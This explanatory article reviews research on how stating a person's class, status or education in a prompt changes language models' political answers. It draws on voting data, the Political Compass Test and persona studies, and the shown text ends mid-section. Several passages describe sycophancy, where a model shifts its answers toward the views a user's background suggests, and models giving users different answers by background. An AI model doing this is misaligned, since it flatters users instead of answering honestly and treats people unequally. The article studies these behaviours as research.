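# Prompting language models with a social class, status or education level, and how it changes their political answers

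## Social roles in prompts, and three meanings of bias

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. What a model writes depends on the text it receives, which can include a person's social background, such as their job, income, class or the age they left school. This background may describe a character the model has to play or the person asking, and in either case it can change the model's answers to political questions. Some researchers study this change because they hope to use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, which only works if a model playing a factory worker answers roughly as factory workers do. Others worry that, in ordinary conversations, a chatbot might give a cleaner and a surgeon different views of taxation.

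### What a prompt does

The text that a model receives is its prompt, and in a chat product it is usually longer than what the user typed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, describes the input as a list of messages, each labelled with its source, such as OpenAI, the developer of an application, or the user. Developer messages, which users may never see, take priority over user messages when the two conflict. Most researchers call such standing instructions the system prompt. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) describes it as a product's default setting, which comes before anything the user writes. An example in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* uses a one-sentence system prompt to give the model the role of a Python coding assistant, and puts the user's question, about sorting a list, in a separate message. The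 basic experiment in this literature has the same form, but the role might be a cleaner and the question might be about the tax system.

The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose a prompt ends with a question and two options, A for "support" and B for "oppose". The model might give A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.15, with the rest spread over other ways of starting a reply. Dividing each of the two by their sum, 0.75, turns them into 80% support and 20% oppose. The usual notation for such a figure is

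P(answer | background, question)

where the upright bar means "given": the probability of an answer, given the background and the question in the prompt. Changing "cleaner" to "surgeon" leaves the model itself exactly as it was. Only the condition to the right of the bar is different. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) defines "persona-assigned" models in this way, as models that take on a persona (the field's word for a described person) at the moment of use, through instructions in the prompt. The notation is a little too neat, though, because everything else in the prompt belongs to the condition as well, down to the order of the answer options.

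Researchers can read these probabilities directly when a model's developer makes them available. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) did this with five open models and 100 American survey questions. They turned the probabilities of the answer options into a distribution for each prompted group and measured its distance from the answers of real people in that group. Their groups differed by race and gender, but the method would work just as well for class. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the replies. A single reply carries much less information. Many studies set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. The model then returns its most probable answer almost every time, so a model at 51% support looks identical to one at 95%.

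Comparing a model's 70% support when it answers as a cleaner with 70% support among real cleaners also involves an assumption, because the first figure describes one program and the second describes many people. The comparison makes sense if the prompt describes someone about whom nothing else is known. The best guess about such a person is the split within the group, so a perfectly informed model would give "support" a probability of 70%. A model that answered "support" every time would match the majority but leave out the other 30%.

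### Playing a cleaner and answering one

A role prompt tells the model to answer as a person with a given background, as in "You are a cleaner who left school at 16", followed by a question on whether the government should reduce income differences. A user description puts the same question after "I am a cleaner who left school at 16", which gives the model information about the person asking without telling it to play that person. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user.

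The two wordings differ by only a couple of words but set quite different tasks. A reply to the role prompt can be judged against what cleaners who left school at 16 actually answer, and it should not be taken as the model's own position. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know do not express the speaker's own view. They do not count playing a role at the user's request as dishonest.

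When the prompt describes the user as a cleaner, a survey of cleaners cannot supply the right answer, because the user is asking the assistant. She presumably knows what cleaners like her think and wants something else, such as the arguments or the likely effect on her wages. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to keep its own opinions on hot-button issues to itself by default, and that rule does not depend on the user's job. Moving the answer towards the views a cleaner presumably holds is accommodation, which most of the literature calls sycophancy.

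Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, put 418 statements from a German voting-advice tool to six models, then added the details of leading members of parliament, once as "I am" and once as "You are". They expected "I am" to shift the models' usual positions partly and "You are" to replace them altogether, but found no notable difference between the two. ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with the conservative CDU-CSU 55% of the time with no politician in the prompt, 63% when the user was Friedrich Merz, the group's leader in parliament, and 68% when the model was told to be Merz. With the Green leader Katharina Dröge, agreement with the Greens rose from 64% to 73% when she was the user and to 70% when she was the model's role. These are old models, and the prompts named the party along with age and training, so the results cannot show the effect of education by itself.

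Newer models differ in whether a role changes their answers more when it is given to the model or to the user. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) tested three models with the same six professional roles both ways, and scored the answers from 0 to 10 on emotional concern about the environment and on beliefs about it. GPT-5.2's scores moved by an average of 1.28 points when the model had the role and 0.74 when the user had it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the averages were 1.68 and 1.93. So a result from "You are" prompts, which give the role to the model, is weak evidence about what users with that background will see.

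### Class, status and education

"Background" can refer to several things that people often confuse. Social class is a position in economic life that a group of people share, and researchers mostly infer it from whether someone owns a business, manages other people, practises a profession or does routine labour. Socioeconomic status is a person's position by income, occupation and education, often combined into a single index. Subjective social status is where people place themselves in the social order, and surveys often measure it by asking respondents to pick a rung on a drawing of a ladder. Education usually means the highest qualification or the years of schooling. It is one part of socioeconomic status, and many studies also examine it alone.

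These measures agree for plenty of people, but they conflict for others. A philosophy graduate on short contracts has a degree and very little money. A builder who left school at 16 might now employ ten people, earn more than most lawyers and still call himself working class. An index that averages income and education could place both of them near the middle, alongside a salaried office worker who resembles neither.

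This matters for prompts because the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. "A person of low socioeconomic status" could be the graduate or the cleaner. "A cleaner who left school at 16" specifies occupation and education and strongly suggests income, so if the answer changes, we can't tell which of the three caused it. If the prompt adds that the cleaner is a socialist, the answer may be due entirely to that word rather than to class.

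Studies do not always distinguish between social class and status. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports on "socioeconomic status" but sorts the models' outputs into upper, middle and lower class. When the prompt asked for the status of a Black person, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "lower class" 12% of the time, compared with 4% for a white person. It is unclear whether this difference concerns pay, type of work or schooling.

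### Shifts, gaps and the gap ratio

The no-role baseline is the set of answers a model gives when the prompt includes no background. The shift is the model's answer to the same question with a background, minus its baseline answer. Because the shift involves no human data, it shows that the background had an effect but not whether that effect was realistic.

The human gap is the difference between two groups' answers among real respondents, and the model gap is the difference between the model's answers to the matching prompts. The gap ratio is the model gap divided by the human gap. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show the percentage of answers supporting a reduction in income differences. The model's baseline, with no role in the prompt, is 80%.

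| Invented figures | Poorer | Richer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Model in the matching role | 90% | 45% | 45 |
| Shift from the 80% baseline | +10 | −35 | |

The gap ratio is (90 − 45) / (70 − 55) = 45 / 15 = 3. The model correctly shows the poorer group as more in favour, but makes the gap between the groups three times its actual size. A ratio of 1 means the model's gap is accurate. Above 1, the model exaggerates the gap; between 0 and 1, it understates it; and below 0, it reverses which group is more in favour.

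The model's picture of the poor is more distorted than its picture of the rich, even though the shift for the rich (−35) is much larger than the shift for the poor (+10). Compared with the human figures, the model is 20 points too high for the poor and 10 points too low for the rich. The shift for the rich is large mostly because the baseline was already far from the human figure for the rich. Subtracting one shift from the other, 10 − (−35), again gives 45 because the baseline cancels out, so the gap ratio does not depend on the baseline.

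A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee accurate answers. If the real figures were 70% for poor people and 55% for rich people, a model that gave 85% and 70% would match the 15-point gap but be 15 points too high for both groups. The ratio also becomes unstable when real groups barely differ. A human gap of 2 points and a model gap of 6 give a ratio of 3, the same as gaps of 15 and 45, but the error in the gap is 4 points instead of 30. Gap ratios should therefore be reported with the percentages behind them.

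### Three things people mean by bias

A model's default lean is the political direction of its no-role baseline. The invented model has one, because its 80% lies above both the poorer and the richer respondents, and no mixture of the two could produce it. Real models often lean left on such tests. All six models that Batzner and colleagues tested agreed least with the right-wing AfD; GPT-4o's agreement was 37% with the AfD and 74% with the Greens. Kunkel and colleagues found that 19 of 31 models scored above the German average on both environmental concern and environmental beliefs. How bad this is depends on what should count as neutral. Kunkel and colleagues note that the greener answers largely match the scientific consensus, which is a different standard from the average voter. A default lean can also be closer to some social groups than to others. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological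 Models* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal respondents with high incomes and good educations.

A model misrepresents a group when its answers in a role differ from those of the people it is meant to portray. The gap ratio measures one form of this, and answers that are too high or too low for a single group are another. A model can also misrepresent how a group writes, apart from its opinions. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, compared models with Reddit and YouTube users from different social strata. They found that the models adjusted their writing style only slightly, often into caricature, and imitated the upper strata better.

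Unequal treatment of users means that people get different answers to the same question because of who they are, when the question gives no reason for a difference. A cleaner and a surgeon should get different replies if they ask which benefits they can claim, but the same facts if they ask whether a wealth tax would raise revenue. Users may not notice that their background is in the prompt. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT with political preferences supplied through its memory of earlier chats or saved custom instructions, so the question itself could be neutral.

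A finding about one of these kinds of bias does not show whether a model has the other two. If the invented model's baseline were 62% instead of 80%, it would fall between the two human groups and the model would no longer lean, but its portraits of rich and poor people would be as exaggerated as before. If the baseline stayed at 80% and the role answers were 70% and 55%, the model would lean left but match both groups exactly when playing them. The numbers in either case don't predict how the model would answer a poor user.

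*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a political role and described the user as a political type. The role explained between 11% and 25% of the variation in where the answers stood on a left–right scale, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far information about the user moved the answers. The study used political types such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" rather than social classes, so the percentages may not apply to roles such as cleaner or surgeon.

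The three models that Kunkel and colleagues prompted with roles rank differently depending on the meaning of bias. Grok 4.1 came closest to the real attitudes of five groups of Germans, with an average error of 1.95 points, and GPT-5.2 was furthest off at 2.29. But GPT-5.2 did best on equal treatment, because its answers changed least with the user's profession. This difference is partly due to the design of the accuracy test, which used "I am" prompts. A model that gives every user the same answer cannot match five groups who disagree with each other, so it scores worse for a consistency that a user might want.

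## Class, education and politics among people and in text

Surveys rarely report results for single jobs such as cleaner or surgeon, so a model's answers in a role are usually compared with survey answers grouped by education or income. Voters do differ by education and income, but less than people often assume, and higher education and higher income no longer go with voting for the same side.

### How Americans vote

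In *Behind Trump's 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025) checked respondents to a Pew Research Center survey against official turnout records to exclude people who said they voted but hadn't. In the 2024 presidential election, college graduates chose Kamala Harris over Donald Trump by 57% to 41%, while voters without a four-year degree chose Trump by 56% to 42%. Postgraduates favored Harris by a wider margin, 65% to 33%.

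Harris's share of the human vote was therefore 15 points higher among graduates than among non-graduates. This gap varied a lot by race. White voters without a degree were about 20 points more likely to support Trump than white graduates were, the difference among Hispanic voters was smaller, and among Black voters education made no meaningful difference. If a role prompt gives a degree but no race, the matching human figure is an average across these racial groups.

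Support for a party can change quickly among both graduates and non-graduates while the gap between them stays about the same. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Mesa (2026) reported in *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* that the Republican lead among voters without degrees had shrunk from 13 points to 2, and that graduates backed the Democrats by 28 points, based on a poll of about 79,500 people. Hopkins (2026), in *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026*, used New York Times estimates for white voters. Between the 2024 presidential vote and the 2026 House vote, the Democratic share rose from 33% to 40% among those without degrees and from 52% to 57% among graduates, so the gap narrowed only from 19 points to 17. A model whose training text stopped in 2024 could therefore estimate the gap about right while misjudging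 the Democratic share in both groups.

Support for the left does not rise with every step of schooling. In early figures from ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), the Democratic share was 48% among the few voters who had not finished high school and 43% among those whose education ended with high school.

The evidence on income is thinner. According to a Financial Times analysis carried by Today in the Markets, most households earning under $50,000 voted for Trump in 2024 and those earning over $100,000 voted for Harris. That was the first time in decades that Democrats had more support among the top third of earners than among poorer groups. Newsday reported, based on the AP VoteCast survey, that Trump had gained support among lower- and middle-income voters.

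Graduates tend to earn more, so some of this apparent income effect could be due to education. *Racial/Ethnic and Socioeconomic Status Differences in Voting Behavior* includes both in one statistical model of the 2024 vote, using data from the American National Election Studies. It compares groups by their odds, which are the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen. With other traits held constant, people with a bachelor's degree had 4.6 times the odds of voting for Harris as people without a high school diploma. People with a household income of $150,000 or more had 1.9 times the odds of those with an income below $30,000. Income had no clear effect on voting for Trump.

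These ratios probably overstate how much education and income move people towards one candidate. The analysis seems to group non-voters with people who voted for someone else, and education and income both make Americans much more likely to vote.

### Education and income part company

In the 1960s, voters with high incomes and voters with more education both tended to support the right. Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty (2021), in *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right*, tracked both patterns from then on, using surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies. They measured the education gap as the percentage of the most educated tenth who vote for left-wing parties minus the percentage among the other nine tenths, and they measured the income gap the same way.

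In the 12 countries with data going back far enough, the education gap was −15 points in the 1960s. It rose steadily, became positive in the 1990s and reached +10 in 2016–2020. The income gap shrank from −15 to about −10. Highly educated voters had moved to the left, while high earners stayed on the right. The paper's title compares the two groups to India's priestly and merchant castes.

Those figures hold other traits constant, including education when the subject is income. Without such adjustments, the income gap went from nearly −20 to about −5, because many of the graduates who moved left were high earners. The prompt "You are in the top tenth of earners" doesn't specify education, so −5 is the right benchmark for it. If two prompts describe people with the same schooling and differ only in income, −10 is closer.

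The pattern has exceptions that matter when a model is given a role. Portugal and Ireland had not yet seen the reversal, and across the sample older people with little education still tended to vote for the left, as their class once did. A model told "You left school at 16" should therefore answer differently if the person is 75 than if they are 25, but most prompts don't give an age. The United States was an exception on income in 2024, if the Financial Times figures are correct, because its high earners did not stay on the right.

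### Taxes and immigration are different questions

Gethin and colleagues looked for the cause in party platforms. They scored manifestos on an economic axis, from redistribution to free markets, and on a sociocultural axis covering issues such as the environment and immigration. High earners favor pro-market parties about as much as they did in the 1960s, but the correlation between a party's sociocultural position and its voters' education rose from 0 in the 1960s to nearly 0.5 in the 2010s. Voters of green parties and anti-immigration parties differ much more in education than in income. The economists conclude that migration, gender and the environment divide voters by education but not by income.

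This evidence is about parties, so it bears only indirectly on individual opinions. A graduate may vote Green because of the climate but have doubts about immigration. Gethin and colleagues also warn that their data cannot establish causes, and that some "sociocultural" disputes, such as those over migration, are partly about money. Still, it is reasonable to expect that in role prompts, education will matter most on immigration and social questions, and income on taxes and benefits. A single left–right score can hide this completely. If prompting a model to answer as a rich graduate moved its answers to the left on immigration and equally far to the right on taxation, the total would not change.

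For redistribution there is also a theory with a definite prediction, which economists usually call the Meltzer–Richard model. In a simplified version, the government taxes all income at the same rate *t* and pays the proceeds out in equal amounts to everyone. Someone with income *y*, in a country where mean income is *ȳ*, pays *ty* and receives *tȳ*. The net gain is

*t*(*ȳ* − *y*)

which is positive for anyone below the mean. Suppose the mean is $50,000 and the tax 20%. Everybody receives $10,000. A person on $40,000 pays $8,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead, while a person on $150,000 pays $30,000 and loses $20,000. A few very large incomes pull the mean above what the typical person earns, so a majority stands to gain.

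So far, the model implies that everyone below the mean would want a tax of 100%, so it also assumes that people work less as taxes rise. If the payment per person is *t*(1 − *t*)*ȳ* instead of *tȳ*, the best rate for someone below the mean is (*ȳ* − *y*)/(2*ȳ*). That is 10% for the person on $40,000 and 25% for someone on $25,000. Anyone at or above the mean prefers no tax at all.

Many people don't know where they stand in the income distribution, although all this assumes that they do. *Information of income position and its impact on perceived tax burden* (Yamamura, 2021) describes two experiments that corrected people's mistakes about their position. As the theory predicts, support for redistribution rose among Argentinians who had thought they were richer than they were, and fell among Swedes who had thought they were poorer.

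In Yamamura's own experiment, 3,475 people in Japan answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and some were told their true position before the second round. Of those told, people who had overestimated their rank now felt their taxes were heavier, but support for redistribution hardly changed. It did rise among the roughly 23% of the sample who put less weight on returning favours.

Self-interest has some effect on opinions about redistribution, but the effect depends on the country and the person. Yamamura points to other influences, including whether people expect to move up or down and whether they blame the poor for being poor. The experiments changed people's idea of their own position, which is close to subjective social status. They didn't measure how far apart rich and poor are to begin with.

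### How little a degree predicts

A 15-point gap between voters with and without a degree is large in an election, but it is nearly useless for guessing one person's vote. About 41% of American voters in 2024 had a degree. Based on figures from Hartig and colleagues, someone who guessed "Harris" for each of them and "Trump" for everyone else would have been right about 56% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing "Trump" for every voter. Having a degree accounts for around 2% of the variation in whether people voted for Harris.

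Among voters, 95% of self-described Republicans chose Trump and 95% of self-described Democrats chose Harris. Adding "Republican" to a description of a graduate therefore changes the best guess about their vote far more than removing the degree would.

Graduates and non-graduates disagree among themselves almost as much as they disagree with each other. The chance that two randomly chosen voters split between Harris and Trump is about 47% if both have degrees, 47% if neither does, and 49% if only one does. Even white voters without degrees, whom Mesa calls the Republicans' strongest demographic base, gave Democrats 40% of their votes in 2026, according to the estimates Hopkins used.

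A model that always chose Harris when prompted as a graduate and Trump when prompted as a non-graduate would pick the more likely answer each time. The model gap would then be 100 points and the human gap 15, a gap ratio of nearly 7.

### Where words stand on class and politics

Language models learn about voters from text, in which people write about class far more loosely than surveys measure it. *The Geometry of Culture* (Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans, 2018) presents a way to measure the associations between words in text using word embeddings, an older and simpler technology than today's chatbots. An embedding program processes a large collection of text and gives each word a list of numbers, which serve as its coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Words that appear in similar contexts end up close together. "Doctor" and "lawyer" can be close even if they never appear in the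 same sentence, because both appear near "work" and "job".

Directions in this space have meaning too. Subtracting the position of "poor" from that of "rich" gives an arrow from poverty towards wealth, and "affluence" minus "poverty" gives a similar one. Kozlowski and colleagues averaged several such pairs to obtain a class axis:

class axis = average of (rich − poor), (affluence − poverty), …

They then measured the cosine of the angle between any other word and this axis. A positive value means the word leans towards wealth, a negative value means it leans towards poverty, and a value near zero means it leans towards neither. They built a political axis from five word pairs, including "liberal" minus "conservative" and "Democrat" minus "Republican".

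Kozlowski and colleagues tested the class axis against people's views by asking 398 Americans to rate 59 items, including jobs, foods, sports and first names, from working class to upper class. The correlation between the ratings and the words' positions on the axis was 0.40 to 0.60, depending on the text and the program, compared with 0.78 to 0.90 for masculine and feminine associations. Text therefore reflects people's views of class, but less closely than their views of gender. The researchers suggest that people may disagree more about class associations, or that pairs such as "rich" and "poor" may not capture class well.

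The researchers mapped words on both axes using an embedding trained on 100 billion words of Google News. "Latte", "Prius" and "Subaru" were liberal and upper class, while "golf", "steak" and "business" were conservative and upper class. "Union", "feminist" and "hippie" were liberal and towards the poorer end, while "pickup", "rancher" and "evangelical" were conservative and towards the poorer end. The researchers chose which words to show, so the map illustrates these associations but doesn't measure how common they are. It does suggest that news text doesn't associate the working class with a single politics. Prompts describing a poor man with a union card and a poor man with a pickup could therefore lead a model in opposite political directions.

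In American books from the start of the twentieth century, the class axis was close to the difference between "beautiful" and "ugly" or "graceful" and "awkward". By the end of the century, it had moved towards the difference between "educated" and "uneducated". If current models absorbed the later association between class and education, a prompt that mentions only wealth may also evoke a university education, and with it the politics of graduates.

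Kozlowski and colleagues caution that associations can differ from the facts. In their example, African American musicians in Detroit helped to create techno, but both the embedding and the survey respondents placed it towards the white end of a racial axis. Similarly, a model might repeat what writers assume about how labourers vote, even if the assumption is wrong.

### Who appears in books

Text also covers some groups of people more than others. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, counted occupation names in Google Books and compared the counts with estimates of the world's workforce in 2023. They also had eight language models invent characters for simulated conversations, and sorted the characters' jobs in the same way.

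| Occupations | World workforce | Mentions in books | Characters invented by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 52.2% | 26.6% to 62.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | 13.6% | up to 13.5% |
| Elementary and farm workers | 40.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% to 6.4% |

Relative to their numbers, professionals appear in books about 120 times as often as farm workers and people in "elementary" jobs, the official term for work such as cleaning and labouring.

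The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Much of the world's workforce farms in poor countries, where few of the books in a digitised library come from, so a comparison with American or European workers would show a smaller difference. The count also depends on which job names are on the list, since a writer is more likely to use "the engineer" than the exact title of someone who packs boxes. To overturn the finding, though, these problems would have to account for a very large difference.

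A model's training text may plausibly, then, describe many kinds of surgeon but only a few kinds of cleaner, leaving the model to fill in the cleaner from general ideas about the working class. That would make its cleaners more alike and more stereotyped than its surgeons. The book counts cannot prove this, because they record how often a job appears, not what anyone wrote about the politics of the people who do it. Models also learn from other text, such as news reports of exit polls, and with enough of these a model could reproduce how non-graduates vote even if its training text describes few of them individually. Developers then train models further on human preferences, which can change the models' answers again.

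Professionals made up 62.2% of the characters Llama 4 invented and 26.6% of those DeepSeek Reasoner invented, although both models probably learned from many of the same kinds of text. This difference suggests that word counts alone don't explain which classes a model's characters belong to.

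## Political questionnaires answered in an assigned role

The simplest way to test whether a class label changes a model's political answers is to have the model complete a political questionnaire with and without an assigned role, then compare the results. This costs little because it doesn't require surveying people, and researchers have done it with hundreds of thousands of roles. Most of these researchers used the same questionnaire.

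### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is a set of 62 statements on a public website, online since 2001. Users answer each one with strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. Some statements are about class and money, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "People are ultimately divided more by class than by nationality". Others are about punishment, religion, sex, abstract art and astrology. The site turns the answers into an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10.

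The site keeps its scoring formula secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and looking for a formula that would reproduce the scores. It turned out to be a simple sum:

score = constant + *w*₁(answer 1) + *w*₂(answer 2) + … + *w*₆₂(answer 62)

Each *w* is the number of points the site gives that answer. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score and 43 towards the social score, with no overlap. One statement, about monopolies, counts towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47.

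The economic score, where one would expect class to matter most, therefore depends on only 18 statements. A one-point shift could come from small changes on many of them or from a complete reversal on one. The economic score is also noisier than the social score, since random answers have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis.

A score near zero is hard to interpret. Random answers average out to zero on both axes, so a model that can't follow the questions gets about the same score as a moderate. Debevc and colleagues also see no reason to assume that the average member of the public would score zero, and what counts as centrist differs between countries.

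### Six models and four class labels

The study that deals most directly with class is *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It gave the test to six models that anyone can download: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Zephyr and OLMo. Each prompt told the model to follow all instructions from the perspective of a person with one stated characteristic. The 21 roles covered four classes (lower, middle, upper middle and upper), four political positions (from far left to far right), three genders, five ages and five countries.

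Each role had 20 differently worded instructions. With ten of them, the model had to pick one of the test's four options and explain its choice. With the other ten, it answered freely, for instance by saying what it would tell a reporter who stopped it on the street. That makes 21 × 20 = 420 prompt variations, 420 × 62 = 26,040 answers from each model and 156,240 in total.

For the multiple-choice answers, Wright and colleagues ran a regression on each of the two scores:

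score = no-role baseline + effect of the role + remainder

The role is the only explanatory variable, so its effect, called the shift, is the average score across the role's wordings minus the average score without a role. The remaining variation is the scatter between wordings. The researchers counted a shift as significant if scatter alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

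Class labels produced significant shifts in almost all the models, as did gender labels. No age or country label did so in any model. Wright and colleagues discuss whether the class labels had an effect, but not which way each label moved the answers. Their result therefore supports the claim that class labels change these models' answers, without showing that "upper class" moves them to the right.

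Luck is not a good explanation for the class effects, which appeared in almost every model. With 21 roles, six models and two scores, there were 252 shifts to test, and about 13 should pass a 5% significance test by luck even if no role had any effect. But none of the 120 shifts for age and country roles passed.

The absence of a shift is harder to interpret than a shift. The role "male" did not significantly change any model's economic score, and Wright and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' default perspective on economics is male. They may be right, but a model that ignored the word "male" would produce the same result.

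Naming a political position had a much larger effect than naming a class. The political label alone moved Mixtral to far-left or far-right answers, although Llama 2 and OLMo moved less. The larger effect is unsurprising, since "far right" nearly determines the answers to many of the statements, while "upper class" only suggests them.

None of the roles mentioned education, and "lower class" suggests both little schooling and a low income, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The models are also old and small by today's standards, and the researchers compressed them to save computing power. Some answers were unusable because the models didn't follow the formatting instructions.

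### The same reasons from opposite roles

Wright and colleagues also looked at the reasons the models gave in about 70,000 free-form answers. For each statement, they separated the answers that supported it from those that opposed it, split them into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They kept the 584 groups that contained an argument and called each one a trope. Most tropes appeared in the answers of at least two models. One was that a just society ensures equal opportunities for all, which Llama 3 once phrased as "regardless of their background or bank account".

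On questions of personal and social values, 32 tropes appeared in far-left, mainstream and far-right roles alike. The researchers grouped supporting and opposing answers separately, so two roles could share a trope only if both took the same side at least once. Models playing opposite extremes therefore sometimes reached the same conclusion for the same reason, at least when writing freely. The researchers made this comparison only for political roles, so it is unknown whether lower-class and upper-class roles also share arguments.

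### Business people and historians

A role that includes a job gives some indication of class, even if it doesn't name one. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models take the Political Compass Test in 200,000 different roles. The roles came from PersonaHub, a collection of short descriptions written by a language model, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. They used software to sort the descriptions into 15 themes and compared each theme with the average of all the roles.

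Business roles were to the right of that average, especially on the economic axis, and history roles were to the left. The differences came from fairly few statements, mostly economic ones. Business roles agreed less than average that land shouldn't be a commodity and that it is sad to see drinking water sold in bottles. They agreed more that people who refuse work should not expect society's support. This fits Kozlowski and colleagues' map of news text, where "business" was among the conservative, upper-class words.

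The study has two weaknesses as evidence about class. The software grouped roles by topic, so a market trader and the head of a bank could both count as business. Some descriptions also state the person's politics. One of the researchers' examples is "A socialist historian from Oxford, England", and a few thousand historians like that would move the theme to the left regardless of what the model associates with the job of historian. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have isolated the effect of occupation.

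They also repeated the test with a political label, either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian", added to every description. Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues had already run the same procedure on four of the models, with the same 200,000 roles, in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024). The table shows how far each label moved the average economic score. Positive numbers mean a move to the right.

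| Model | "Right-authoritarian", 2024 study | "Right-authoritarian", 2025 study | "Left-libertarian", 2024 study | "Left-libertarian", 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.18 | +1.42 | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19 | +4.52 | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.29 | +1.59 | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60 | +1.82 | −1.99 | +1.12 |

The right-wing label moved every model to the right in both studies. With the left-wing label, all four models changed direction from one study to the next. This may be partly because the later study cleaned up the role descriptions first. Small models may also have trouble with the word "libertarian", which in American politics is often associated with free markets. The three larger models in the later study, with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all moved left as intended. For small models, though,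 even the direction of a shift can depend on details of the set-up, and a class label is a weaker signal than either political label.

### How far a role can move a model

Newer models follow political roles closely. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote 12 roles, each at least a paragraph long, with moderate to extreme positions on the economic left and right and on the libertarian and authoritarian sides of social issues. Each model answered a 70-statement questionnaire similar to the Political Compass Test ten times in each role and ten times with no role. The researchers scored the resulting 63,700 answers from 0 to 100 on each axis.

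The assigned role accounted for 88% of the variation in economic scores and 93% of the variation in scores on an axis from progress to tradition. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either. The figures for role are high partly because the researchers chose roles that were far apart. The low figure for the choice of model is more informative, since a model that stayed at its default position whatever the role would have raised it.

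The extreme right-wing economic role moved the models 52 points on average, and the extreme left-wing one moved them 38. Almost all the models started on the left, so they had further to move in the right-wing role, and the larger shift doesn't show that they adopted it more fully. They ended 8 points from the left end of the economic axis in the left-wing role and 11 points from the right end in the right-wing role. Starting positions could also affect the size of the shift in class roles, as in the invented example of richer and poorer people, where the richer role had the larger shift.

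Models also had trouble separating the economic and social axes. Their answers were rarely economically left and socially traditional, or economically right and socially progressive, even when they were assigned a role that combined those views. Debevc and colleagues found a similar problem in eight smaller models, most of which did not become more authoritarian when told to play the authoritarian left.

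This could be a serious problem for class roles because of how income and education divide voters. Someone poor with little schooling is more likely than most to be left-wing on taxes and traditional on social issues, and a rich graduate is more likely to be the reverse. These two combinations were the hardest to get from the models. None of these studies tested whether a class role also moves both axes in the same direction, but it seems likely enough to be worth checking before relying on a model's portrayal of a working-class voter.

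A model's default political position is a poor guide to the range of positions it will express. *POW* (2025) tested 28 models with tasks that drew out political positions indirectly. Many had the usual left-liberal default but differed in which other positions they would express.

Labels that don't mention politics have a smaller and less consistent effect than labels that do. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave eight models roles based on gender, ethnicity, country and language, though not on class or education. They used their own scoring for the Political Compass statements, from −1 to +1. In the role of a "person of white ethnicity", Gemini 2.0 Flash moved 0.61 to the right on economics. Llama 3.3 moved by at most 0.08 for any gender, about 4% of the scale. In the later study by Bernardelle and colleagues, the label "right-authoritarian" moved Llama 3.3 by 5.2 points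 on the economic axis, or 26% of the scale. The two studies score answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but one kind of label can clearly have little effect on a model's answers while another has a large effect.

### Do newer models take up class roles at all?

In *Two-Faced Social Agents*, Suresh (2025) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the roles of 15 American school students of low, middle or high socioeconomic status. The descriptions included the parents' income, education and jobs, the school's location and the student's access to test preparation. In these roles, the models answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, a university admissions test, and 16 questions about economic preferences.

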